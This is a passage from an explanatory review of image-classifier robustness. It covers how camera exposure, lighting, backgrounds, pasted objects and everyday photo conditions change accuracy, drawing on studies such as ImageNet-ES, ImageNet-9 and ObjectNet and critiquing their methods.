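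*Object Recognition under Multifarious Conditions* (Temel, Lee and AlRegib, 2019), a later paper by the same team, found that the choice of camera affected both services' accuracy less than the background or viewing angle did. Accuracy was highest for front views and white backgrounds, and lowest for views from above and for a real office and living room. These averages include the edited versions. The effect of the background may also be partly an effect of light, because a photo studio is lit differently from a living room. Both services may have changed since 2019.

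### Photographs of a screen

To test light and camera settings directly, Baek and colleagues built a small dark room with a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps. They displayed photographs from a 200-label subset of ImageNet on the screen and photographed them again to create ImageNet-ES, short for "environment and sensor". Each of the 1,000 photographs in its test set appears with the lamps on and off. In each light, the camera took five pictures on automatic exposure and one at each of 27 manual settings, which combine three exposure times (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second), three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16) and three gains (ISO 250, 2,000 and 16,000).

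The longest exposure time collects 250 times as much light as the shortest, the widest aperture lets in about 10 times as much as the narrowest, and the highest gain amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest. The brightest combination of settings is therefore about 164,000 times as bright as the darkest, and some of the pictures have lost nearly all detail.

ResNet-50, a convolutional network, correctly classified 86.3% of the original photographs but only 32.2% of the pictures taken on automatic exposure. Its average over all 27 manual settings was 50.2%, so a random manual setting would have worked better on average than automatic exposure. The best manual setting gave 80.1%. The largest version of DINOv2, a much bigger network trained on far more images, fell only from 94.7% to 84.3% on automatic exposure.

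The lamps had much less effect than the camera settings. On automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed the networks' accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points. ResNet-50 was about 79% accurate with its five best manual settings, whether the lamps were on or off. With its five worst, it was 4.5% accurate with the lamps on and 6.2% with them off. At a fixed manual setting, the lamps changed a network's accuracy by up to 18.2 points, because the camera no longer compensated for them.

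A screen produces its own light, which helps explain why the lamps had so little effect. It may also explain why automatic exposure did poorly, because when part of the frame is dark, the camera tends to brighten the whole picture, which can wash out a glowing screen. Baek and colleagues note that a screen doesn't reproduce how light falls on a solid object, and suggest using printed photographs or real objects instead.

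ImageNet-ES also lets researchers compare software edits directly with real camera pictures. When the researchers added stronger software edits to ResNet-50's training, its accuracy on software-damaged pictures rose from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell slightly, from 50.4% to 49.1%. Good accuracy on edited photographs is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can cope with photographs that were badly exposed in the camera.

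### Photographs of printed pictures

The follow-up used paper-like prints, which reflect light as most objects do. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, printed the same 1,000 photographs on separate A4 sheets of PVC and fixed each sheet to a board 28 centimeters from the camera. They varied the strength of two lamps, on the left and right, to produce six kinds of light. In each light, the camera again took five pictures of each print with automatic settings and 27 with manual settings, for a total of 192,000. The researchers cropped out the blank part of the sheet and named the collection ImageNet-ES-Diverse.

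They also proposed Lens, a way to choose the exposure. The camera takes a picture at every manual setting, and the program keeps the one with the highest classifier confidence. Lens needs no labels or retraining. Taking all 27 pictures requires about 2.4 seconds, though a version that takes fewer is faster. The table gives average top-1 accuracy for 12 networks, which averaged 90.7% on the original photographs.

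| How the exposure was chosen | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES-Diverse (prints) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One fixed manual setting for everything | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best manual setting for each picture and network | 95.4% | 77.3% |

The last row is an upper limit that no user could reach, because finding the best setting requires knowing the right label. It can exceed the accuracy on the originals because a network gets 27 attempts at each picture and can get some right by luck.

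Lens scored about 26 points higher than automatic exposure on both collections, and the researchers concluded that cameras should set exposure to suit the classifier rather than people. On the prints, though, Lens was barely better than a single well-chosen setting used for all of them. The researchers acknowledge that Lens can also fail when a classifier is confident and wrong.

Im and colleagues found the same pattern with CLIP. A version that classified 87.6% of the original pictures correctly reached 49.0% on ImageNet-ES and 37.7% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse with automatic exposure. Choosing the exposure with Lens raised these figures to 82.5% and 61.1%. Of seven methods that adapt a model to each test picture after the camera has taken it, the best reached 58.2% and 41.7% with automatic exposure. Adding software changes in brightness and color to these methods made almost no difference or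 lowered accuracy.

These comparisons suggest that ordinary automatic exposure is bad for classifiers, but they all rest on automatic pictures taken in two laboratory set-ups by one research group, and a later replication had a very different result. If automatic exposure is bad for classifiers, most people with a phone would get poor results even in good light.

### The same pictures, photographed again

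In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) chose 20 of the 1,000 source photographs at random, printed them on vinyl and photographed the prints in a dark room. They used the same 27 manual settings, a different camera, and a studio light at five strengths from 1% to 100%. They did this in four set-ups, with a small or large print and with or without zoom, and tested the same 12 networks.

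| Set-up | Width of a typical print | Width after cropping | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES-Diverse images | not stated | 278 pixels | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 2.1 cm | 310 pixels | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 2.1 cm | 840 pixels | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 13 cm | 1,925 pixels | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
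| Large print, zoomed in | 13 cm | 5,185 pixels | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

Accuracy with automatic exposure ranged from 28.4% to 87.6% for the same 20 photographs. Lens was 20.6 points better than automatic exposure on the released images, but between 0.6 and 1.6 points worse in the four new set-ups.

Print size made the largest difference among the new set-ups. Most of the source photographs are about 500 pixels wide, so at 600 pixels to the inch they print at the size of a large postage stamp. Enlarging the prints to 13 centimeters raised accuracy by 32 points without zoom, whereas zooming in on the small prints raised it by only 7. The printing is more likely to be the main problem than a shortage of pixels, because the small pictures already had enough pixels after cropping for a network that takes 224 by 224. A printer builds up shades from patterns of tiny dots, and it has very few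 dots for each pixel of a stamp-sized picture, so the print loses detail that zooming in can't restore.

The released images were probably small prints too. One of the 20 source photographs is 2,304 pixels wide, and its released version is 1,370 pixels wide, about five times as wide as most of the other released images. This difference would arise if the original team had printed every photograph at its own pixel size instead of enlarging the small ones to fill the sheet.

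Small prints cannot explain the whole difference, however, because Yuan's small prints still did 25.5 points better on automatic exposure than the released images. With the best manual setting for each picture, the gap was only 4.6 points (last column of the table). Much worse prints or much harder light should have lowered the scores of the released manual pictures too, so most of the 25.5 points seem to come from how the original camera set its automatic exposure.

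Yuan and colleagues noticed that the released pictures taken with automatic exposure were dark and blurry. They suggest that the camera may have measured the light across the whole frame and darkened the picture to keep a white sheet from coming out too bright, which made the small photograph in the middle too dark. A typical cropped picture takes up only about 0.2% of the original frame, and much of the rest was white sheet. They could not confirm this explanation without the uncropped pictures. Their own small prints filled a similarly tiny part of the frame, also on white, yet automatic exposure did about as well there as the best fixed setting. If measuring the white sheet was the cause, the two cameras must have measured it differently.

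Twenty photographs are a small sample, and each one counts for 5 percentage points of a network's score. They also seem harder than average, since the score with automatic exposure was 28.4% on these 20 and 34.2% on the full set of released prints. But every set-up used the same 20, so the choice of photographs cannot explain the differences between set-ups.

The results with large prints are reassuring for phone users. When the picture was sharp and filled much of the frame, the networks averaged 87.6% across lamp strengths from 1% to 100%, with no special choice of exposure. Brightness alone seems to cause few errors if the camera can compensate for it. This finding does not extend to shadows and glare. The shadows on an object in a flat print are part of the ink, so they stay the same when the lamp moves.

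To include real shadows, Yuan and colleagues ran a pilot with four scale models, a dog, a frog and two cars, in front of black cloth. They lit the models with dim reflected light, light from the front or light from behind. Automatic exposure averaged 62.5% and Lens 51.4%, so Lens again had no advantage. With four objects and three kinds of light, each picture counts for more than 8 points in a network's score. The results combine the three kinds of light, so readers can't tell whether light from behind caused more errors than light from the front. The scoring was also uneven, because any of 118 ImageNet labels counted as correct for the dog but only 3 for the frog. The best of 288 manual settings gave 97.9%, but with that many attempts a right answer may be luck.

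### Relit photographs

An image generator can also vary the direction of the light by redrawing a photograph as if the lamps had been elsewhere. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) did this with 300 ordinary photographs from 30 categories. They relit each one with three lights at random positions and strengths, and also with lights they found by searching for ones that caused errors. Four CLIP-type models then classified the object in each image using a list of 80 labels.

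| Model | Original photographs | Random lights | Lights searched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |

On average, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 78% with random lights and to about 61% with lights found by search. The middle column shows an average-case test and the right-hand column a worst-case test, so a user should not expect 46% or 51% from an ordinary change of lamp. Even the random lights were not sampled from the lighting in people's homes.

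The drop from the first column to the second may not be due to light alone, because the generator redraws the whole picture and can also alter an object's texture or outline. GPT-4o rated how natural the pictures looked on a 4-point scale, and the originals scored 3.65 while the randomly relit ones scored between 2.24 and 2.56. Redrawing each photograph without changing its light and counting the errors would have been a useful control. The comparison between random and searched-for lights is fairer, because the generator redrew both sets. It shows that the position and strength of the lights can matter a lot for some models. EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four, lost the least accuracy.

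Liu and colleagues also tested chat-style models on other tasks, whose scores cannot be compared with those in the table. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of questions correctly with the original photographs, 50% with random lights and 43% with lights chosen to cause errors. Its captions were less affected. GPT-4 scored their consistency with the picture at 72.1% for the originals, 69.2% with random lights and 61.6% with the chosen lights. The researchers had searched for the harmful lights using CLIP-type models, not LLaVA, so a search aimed at LLaVA might have found worse ones. These models are now old, and the study did not test the large commercial assistants.

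In a rendered scene, a researcher can change the lamps without changing the objects, which avoids the redrawing problem. *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026) uses this control to train networks to represent the light explicitly.

### Traces of the camera

Two phones can take different pictures of the same suitcase in the same light because their lenses, sensors and software differ. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) investigated whether such differences remain in the features a network computes from a picture. They tested 47 vision encoders using 356,459 Flickr photographs that included a record of the camera and its settings.

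The researchers trained a simple program to guess the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's features. Certain cameras might be more popular for certain subjects, such as birds, so they covered the central 95% of each photograph to hide what it showed. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The program was right more than 20% of the time with every CLIP-type encoder, and more than 30% with some. It could also predict the exposure, aperture and gain better than chance.

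To find out whether a trace of the camera could interfere with classification, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They gave an encoder one picture from a pair and had it find the other among many pictures of different subjects by comparing features. Some encoders were almost always right when the wrong pictures came from the other type of camera, but accuracy could fall below 85% when they came from the same type as the first picture. In these errors, the encoder rated a different scene from a similar camera as a closer match than the same scene from a different camera. The effect was strongest in CLIP-type encoders.

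An effect on picture matching may not carry over to naming objects, because a suitcase usually differs from a forklift by far more than one camera differs from another. The camera's trace is more likely to matter when two labels are already close, or when the training pictures for one label came mostly from one kind of camera, so that a classifier could use the trace as a shortcut to the label. Ramos and colleagues showed how this can happen with file compression, which also leaves a trace that people rarely notice. They labeled each test picture by its most similar training pictures. Several CLIP-type encoders made many more errors when the training pictures with the wrong labels had the same compression as the test picture and those with the right label did not.

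## Tests with edited photographs: changing the background and nearby objects

Moving a lamp or a camera changes the pixels of the object itself. Photo-editing software can change the context without changing those pixels, so if the classifier's label changes, the cause is either the new context or a side effect of the editing.

Researchers edit photographs in three ways. They remove the labeled object to see whether the classifier can predict its label from the surroundings alone. They replace the background to see whether the classifier still names the object correctly. They also add or remove other objects nearby to see whether this changes the answer. Replacing a background or adding an object produces a composite, an image made by pasting part of one photograph into another. A composite may have a visible seam, light from the wrong side or an object of the wrong size for the scene, any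 of which could also cause an error.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, the best-known test of this kind. It uses photographs from ImageNet, with the labels grouped into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish). There are 450 test images per class, and several edited versions of each photograph.

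In some versions of the photographs, the object was blacked out or covered with a repeated strip of the background. Networks trained only on these pictures classified 40 to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore carry a lot of information about the class, although some of the score may come from the size of the gap where the object had been. Classifiers trained on ImageNet in the usual way got only 12 to 21% of the strip-covered pictures right. They usually can't identify a missing object from its surroundings, but the surroundings may still affect their answers when the object is present.

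To measure that influence, the researchers cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. In one version the background came from the same class, such as a dog on another dog's lawn. In another it came from a class chosen at random, such as a dog on a fish's seabed. They defined the background gap as:

background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

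Both sets of pictures have seams and mismatched light, so subtracting the accuracy on one set from the accuracy on the other should cancel most of the effect of pasting. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for five classifiers trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for five trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the full ImageNet's finer labels or larger size explained this difference, but neither explained much of it.

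Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) used the same test in *LeVLJEPA* to compare a new way of training vision-language models with the methods behind CLIP and SigLIP. They trained three encoders of the same design on about 92 million captioned pictures, then added a simple classifier trained on unedited ImageNet-9 photographs.

| Classifier | Original photographs | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
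|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet (2020) | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on the nine classes (2020) | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| CLIP's training method (2026) | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 |
| SigLIP's training method (2026) | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA (2026) | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 |

(The gaps come from the unrounded figures.)

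Kuhn and colleagues concluded that LeVLJEPA was the least sensitive to background because it lost the least accuracy between the original photographs and the random-class composites. But that drop includes the effect of pasting, and LeVLJEPA and the encoder trained with SigLIP's method are nearly tied on the background gap. The gap is only slightly smaller for the 2026 classifiers than for the older ones trained on the nine classes. Those are the fairest older comparison because the 2026 classifiers also learned their final step from the nine classes. The 2026 classifiers tested are medium-sized research models, though, and the largest models of that year might do better.

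In a worst-case test, Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a classifier assign the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background, for example, made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. With randomly chosen backgrounds, the same kind of classifier still classified about three in four objects correctly.

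### Eight objects on eight backgrounds

An average over random backgrounds can hide large differences between particular combinations of object and background. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested these combinations separately on 40 ImageNet classifiers, whose top-1 accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 63.1% to 88.9%.

The pictures came from Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Li took 100 cut-out objects for each of eight labels and 100 patches of each of eight backgrounds, then pasted every object once onto each kind of background, which gave 6,400 composites. Each object was centered and took up about 60% of the picture's width or height. For each of the eight labels, Li added up a classifier's confidence in all the ImageNet labels that belong to it, and counted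 the one with the highest total as the classifier's answer. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Li also pasted each object onto plain gray. The table gives the average change in accuracy across 20 of the classifiers, in percentage points, when one of the eight backgrounds replaced the gray.

| | Sky | Tree | Concrete wall | Grass | Snow | Sea | Building | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
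| Car | −12.1 | −13.3 | −21.0 | −18.9 | −12.2 | −9.4 | −14.6 | **−12.1** |
| Bus | −6.4 | −3.7 | **−16.0** | −13.3 | −4.1 | −9.7 | −13.9 | −6.0 |
| Dog | **−0.4** | −0.1 | −1.6 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −2.3 | −14.8 | −18.9 | −10.9 | **−21.4** | −6.5 | −1.3 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −14.1 | −2.0 | **−23.9** | −20.3 | −23.7 | −13.5 | −8.0 |
| Airplane | −5.5 | −39.4 | −26.9 | −44.1 | −30.2 | −36.5 | **−51.3** | −4.2 |
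| Horse | −3.5 | −0.8 | −14.5 | −9.0 | **−10.7** | −8.6 | −13.8 | −2.9 |
| Train | −2.1 | **−3.3** | +1.0 | −3.6 | −3.1 | −3.8 | +1.3 | −1.8 |

Scores for airplanes fell 51 points on buildings but only 4 on clouds, while scores for dogs barely changed on any background. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. ImageNet has 118 labels that count as a dog and only one that counts as an airplane, so a classifier that spread its confidence evenly over all its labels would answer "dog". The classifier can therefore be marked correct on an unclear picture of a dog, but probably not on an unclear picture of an airplane.

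Airplanes lost 21 points more on buildings than on snow, although buildings appear in 37% of COCO's photographs of airplanes and snow in only 1%, so the rarest combination did not produce the largest loss. One possible reason is that buildings also appear in 69% of the photographs of buses and 61% of those of cars, so a building may raise the scores for "bus" and "car" as well as lowering the score for "airplane".

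The largest gain in accuracy over a plain gray background was 1.3 points, which was within the margin of error. Fitting backgrounds, such as sky behind an airplane, lowered accuracy less than unrelated ones did. For objects this large, the composites show that context can reduce accuracy but give no clear evidence that it can improve it.

### Does the hardest pairing stay hard?

Li wanted to know whether a set of difficult backgrounds chosen with some classifiers would also be difficult for others. A pairing gives each of the eight objects a different background, and there are 40,320 possible pairings. Li used 20 of the classifiers to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy, shown in bold in the table. Because each background can be used only once, some objects don't get their worst one. For example, accuracy on cars fell more with concrete walls than with clouds, but the pairing gave the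 walls to buses.

The test was then run on the other 20 classifiers, which had not been used to make the choice. Their baseline was 200 random pairings of the same objects and background patches, so any difference in accuracy must come from which object was on which background.

On the pictures used to choose the pairing, accuracy fell from 49.8% to 42.4%. That result is inconclusive, because the hardest of 40,320 pairings will have low accuracy partly by chance. Li therefore repeated the test with 1,600 new photographs. Accuracy averaged 50.3% on the random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing, a drop of 6.6 points (likely range 4.2 to 8.8). A third set of photographs gave a similar drop of 7.1 points.

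Two combinations caused most of the drop. On the new photographs, classifiers were 22.9 points less accurate on airplanes against buildings than on airplanes against their random backgrounds, and 13.9 points less accurate on trucks against the sea. These two combinations account for 4.6 of the 6.6 points when averaged over the eight objects. When Li removed airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. This is good evidence that certain combinations are hard for many classifiers, but weaker evidence that unusual backgrounds are a problem for objects in general.

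Classifiers with lower ImageNet accuracy tended to lose more accuracy on the new photographs. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, lost 11.5 points, while the most accurate of the 40 classifiers, a large transformer called EVA Giant, lost 4.6. A small network, a version of the MobileNet design used in the suitcase app, lost 8.5.

### Pasting an object back onto its own photograph

The averages on the new photographs leave out 6 of the 20 classifiers because they failed a control. Li cut each object out of its photograph and pasted it back in the same place, over its own surroundings. The result looks almost the same as the original and the context is unchanged, so a different answer must come from the editing. Li excluded a classifier if its number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Two classifiers failed the same control on the first set. These failures show that an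 almost invisible edit can change a classifier's accuracy by more than a percentage point.

The control can miss some effects of pasting. It counts only the net change, so a classifier with 20 new errors and 20 new correct answers would pass. It also misses sloppy cutting. A thin rim of sky left around an airplane is invisible when the airplane is pasted back onto the same sky, but shows up as a bright outline against a dark building. When Li trimmed one pixel off the edge of every object to check for this, the drop was 6.8 points instead of 6.6. Blurring the edges also made little difference, as did including all 20 classifiers. Pasting is therefore unlikely to explain why the hardest pairing was harder than the random ones.

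Studies that compare a composite directly with the original photograph give weaker evidence about context, because the difference also includes the effect of pasting. In the ImageNet-9 tests, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet fell 19.9 points, from 96.2% on the originals to 76.3% on random-class backgrounds. But it fell 13.9 points even when the new background came from the same class. Seams, scale and light probably caused much of that 13.9-point loss, and only the remaining 6.0 points came from the change of class.

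*Noise or Signal* also reports that a classifier needs the background to classify about 35% of images correctly, and the same problem affects this figure. Xiao and colleagues counted the images that the classifier got right in the original but wrong when the object was pasted onto a background from a random class. Some of those errors would have happened on any pasted background, so 35% is probably too high.

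### Inserting an elephant

Adding an object to a photograph can test whether nearby objects affect what a program recognizes. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room. They were testing object detectors, programs that draw a labeled box around each object they find. In some positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labeled the elephant "chair". The results for other objects changed too, even for some that the elephant did not touch. The detector stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it changed a chair's label to "couch".

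The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. To measure that, Rosenfeld and colleagues took 29 images, slid an inserted object across each in steps of 5 pixels, and compared the detections of the original objects before and after the insertion. They scored each position from 0 to 1 for how well the two sets of boxes and labels matched. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions, mostly because the inserted object covered one of the detected objects. Where it covered none of them, the score fell below 0.5 at 4.5% of positions.

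In an experiment on one image, pixels both near an object and far from it affected its label. A detector had labeled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box around the cat did not correct the label, but blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box changed it to "cat". When the researchers then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog".

Pasting may have caused some of these errors. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the inserted objects had abrupt edges, unlike those in the training photographs, and that changes far from the inserted object could also come from how detectors handle overlapping boxes. When two boxes overlap, a detector usually keeps the one with the higher confidence and deletes the other. If the inserted object hides the stronger box, the weaker one may reappear, and the change can spread from box to box across the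 image. A classifier that gives one label to the whole picture has no such step, so the results for detectors do not apply to it directly.

### New backgrounds in 2025 and 2026

Two recent projects have tested the effect of context on a larger scale, one by swapping in photographs of other places and the other by generating new scenes with AI.

*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors on COCO objects pasted onto photographs of real places. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, so a detector that had missed 10 objects out of 100 would miss between 19 and about 33. False alarms fell by 33% to 61%, but this may be weak evidence about the effect of context, because the researchers had chosen backgrounds with no detectable objects.

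They also scored how well each object fitted its new background, on a scale from −1 to 1, by comparing how often the two occur together in photographs with how often they would by chance. A pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden. Detectors did best in the middle of the range, rather than in the most fitting scenes. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a detector learns the details of typical scenes, and that an object pasted into such a scene doesn't match those details, for instance because its size or lighting is wrong.

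The pattern also appeared in unedited photographs, so pasting cannot fully explain it. The researchers sorted about 36,000 objects into five equal groups by how well they fitted their scene. Compared with the middle group, detectors missed 29 to 66% more objects in the worst-fitting group and 8 to 23% more in the best-fitting group. However, the groups may differ in other ways, such as object size.

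In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) built a collection called COVAR by taking 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and having an AI model redraw each one with 20 different backgrounds, including a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. A CLIP model lost an average of 23.8 percentage points of accuracy. As in Li's table, the loss varied widely between classes. Three classes lost hardly any accuracy, and three others lost more than 50 points. The best of 18 CLIP-type models classified 65.2% of the redrawn pictures correctly.

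The researchers then asked how many errors came from the background. For each error they made a heat map, an overlay that marks the image regions that contributed most to a label. They divided the image into regions, blocked each in turn and measured how much this weakened the match between picture and label. They attributed an error to the background if the heat map for the wrong label lay mostly there. Only 15.6% of the CLIP model's errors on the new backgrounds were of this kind, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Confusions between similar things, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, were much more common.

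The CLIP model misclassified 47.8% of the redrawn pictures, but errors attributed to the background affected only about 7 pictures in 100. That seems too few to explain the 24-point drop in accuracy from changing the background. One possible explanation is that the generator altered some of the objects, so the change of context did not cause those errors. Another is that a heat map shows where the evidence for the wrong label was, but not what evidence was missing. Suppose a classifier used the forest to tell a chimpanzee from a similar ape. If the chimpanzee is shown in a kitchen, the classifier can use only the face and may choose the wrong ape. The heat map will then mark the face, although the change of background caused the error.

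Agarwal and colleagues also shrank the objects. This lowered the CLIP model's accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the share of errors driven by the background from 15.6% to 33.9%. A small object gives the classifier less evidence, so the background has more influence on its prediction.

Generated pictures have to be checked, because the object may no longer be in them. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated pictures with 14 changes of weather and style, such as snow, each at five strengths. At high strengths, the generator sometimes turned the object into something else, so a classifier that didn't name the original object wasn't making an error. The researchers built an automatic filter that removed 88% of the pictures that had lost the object, but also 12% of the good ones. An earlier type of filter had removed 36% of the good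 pictures, mostly hard ones, which made a classifier look more robust than it was. Snow can also cover the object, so these results don't measure the effect of context alone.

### Is using context a mistake?

Many of these studies treat reliance on the background as a flaw, though one could object that using context is sensible, since most objects appear where one would expect and people use context too. Xiao and colleagues note that the background can be necessary when the object is blurry. They still suspect that classifiers rely on the background more than people do, because people can recognize most ImageNet objects without it, but their study did not test people.

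Zhang and colleagues showed how much a scene helps people name small objects, and also tested which properties of the scene matter. The benefit remained when they blurred the surroundings moderately and disappeared only with heavy blur. Cutting the surroundings into many small pieces and shuffling them also reduced the benefit. People seem to use the rough layout of a scene more than its details.

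*When Pigs Fly* reports results for people and models on the same composites. People again saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Sizes in the table are in degrees of the visual field; a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.

| Size of object | Original photograph | Object without scene | Pasted onto a fitting scene | Pasted onto a clashing scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 degree | 56.0% | 10.1% | 18.8% | 5.9% |
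| About 2 degrees | 66.8% | 38.9% | 48.6% | 22.3% |
| About 4 degrees | 78.9% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 38.8% |
| About 8 degrees | 88.7% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 59.0% |

The wrong scene clearly misleads people. The last two columns both involve pasted objects, so the difference between them, which ranges from 12 to 27 points, is a human version of the background gap. Pasting alone also lowers people's accuracy. They named the largest objects less often in a fitting composite than with no scene at all, perhaps because of the seams and the wrong relative sizes. In rendered rooms, people also found objects harder to name at two to four times their normal size, although larger objects are usually easier.

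The input to the models in the study also indicated which object to name. CRTNet, a network designed to combine an object with its scene, had an accuracy gap of 21 to 40 points between fitting and clashing composites, larger than people's at every object size. DenseNet, a standard convolutional network that received little more than the object as input, had a gap of at most 7 points. But DenseNet correctly named only 13.1% of the smallest objects in the original photographs, compared with 50.2% for CRTNet and 56.0% for people.

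The human results also allow a rough estimate of when context is worth using. For the smallest objects, seeing the scene raised people's accuracy by 45.9 points in the original photographs and lowered it by 4.2 points in clashing ones, so ignoring the scene would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 92% of scenes clashed. For the largest objects, the gain was 11.3 points and the loss 18.4, which lowers that threshold to about 38%. Both thresholds are probably too low, since some of the loss came from pasting the objects into new scenes.

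The objection is therefore right that using context is normal and usually helps, especially with small objects, but this does not excuse errors on large, clear objects. People also normally have much longer than a fifth of a second to look, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that people can recognize objects out of context when given more time.

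## Ordinary photographs: which conditions go with errors

Renderers, laboratory lamps and photo-editing software let researchers change one thing at a time, but the pictures are often unlike any that a person would take. Ordinary photographs avoid this problem, but their conditions tend to change together. To deal with this, some researchers told people exactly how to take the photographs, and others recorded how existing photographs differed.

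### Household objects photographed at home

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. The worker's phone displayed the name of an object, such as a chair, and randomly chosen instructions for photographing it: one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations, and a camera angle from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. A box drawn over the camera's picture showed how to turn the object, and workers usually matched the rotation to within about 20 degrees. A chair might therefore be photographed on its back in a bathroom, which is rare in photographs people choose to put online.

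The researchers discarded almost half of the 95,824 photographs, including many that showed an object on a screen instead of a real one. The remaining 50,000 cover 313 kinds of object, of which 113 are also ImageNet classes. On these shared classes, six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet's own photographs. ResNet-152, a convolutional network, got 29% right. Seven people asked to identify the objects in the pictures were right about 95% of the time.

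The general look of phone pictures could have caused some of the drop. To check, Barbu and colleagues retrained ResNet-152's last layer on ObjectNet photographs. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with 8 photographs per class, and to only 50% with 64, so the look was probably not the main cause.

Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for the room and the camera angle. Keeping only the conditions with the highest accuracy removed most of the drop.

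These gaps are too large because the researchers ranked the conditions from best to worst separately for each class, then averaged the results. This method produces a gap even when a condition has no effect. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. If the room made no difference, the best and worst rooms would still differ by roughly 12 to 15 points in an average class, so chance could explain most of the 15-point gap. For the three camera angles, with about 55 photographs each, chance would produce a gap of only 9 or 10 points. ObjectNet is therefore good evidence that these photographs are hard for classifiers, but weaker evidence about which condition makes them hard. The researchers neither set nor recorded the lighting, so ObjectNet provides no separate measurement of its effect.

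### Testing the object instead of the whole scene

ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs include other things in the room. For *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs of classes that the two datasets share, and gave the classifiers only what was inside the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures for whole photographs, which removes about a quarter to a third of the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet.

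The gain was larger, 20 to 30 points, when Borji ran the same code on both the boxes and the whole photographs. This comparison is fairer, since the published figures may have come from a more elaborate method, such as combining a classifier's answers for several altered copies of each picture. The reanalysis gave bananas the most attention because accuracy on them rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. But a large gap remained. In an earlier version of the work, *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) estimated that adding even 30 points to the best published results would leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

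Cropping removes the other objects, but it also enlarges the one that remains. If the classifier receives the whole photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, a banana that spans a fifth of the frame is about 45 pixels wide. After cropping, it can be up to 224 pixels wide. Borji's gain therefore combines the effects of context and size. A phone user who moves closer to an object also gets both benefits.

Some of the remaining errors are excusable. While drawing the boxes, Borji found a printer too dimly lit to recognize easily, socks and shovels mostly hidden by the hand holding them, and a few wrong labels, including one for a pillow.

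### What newer models score

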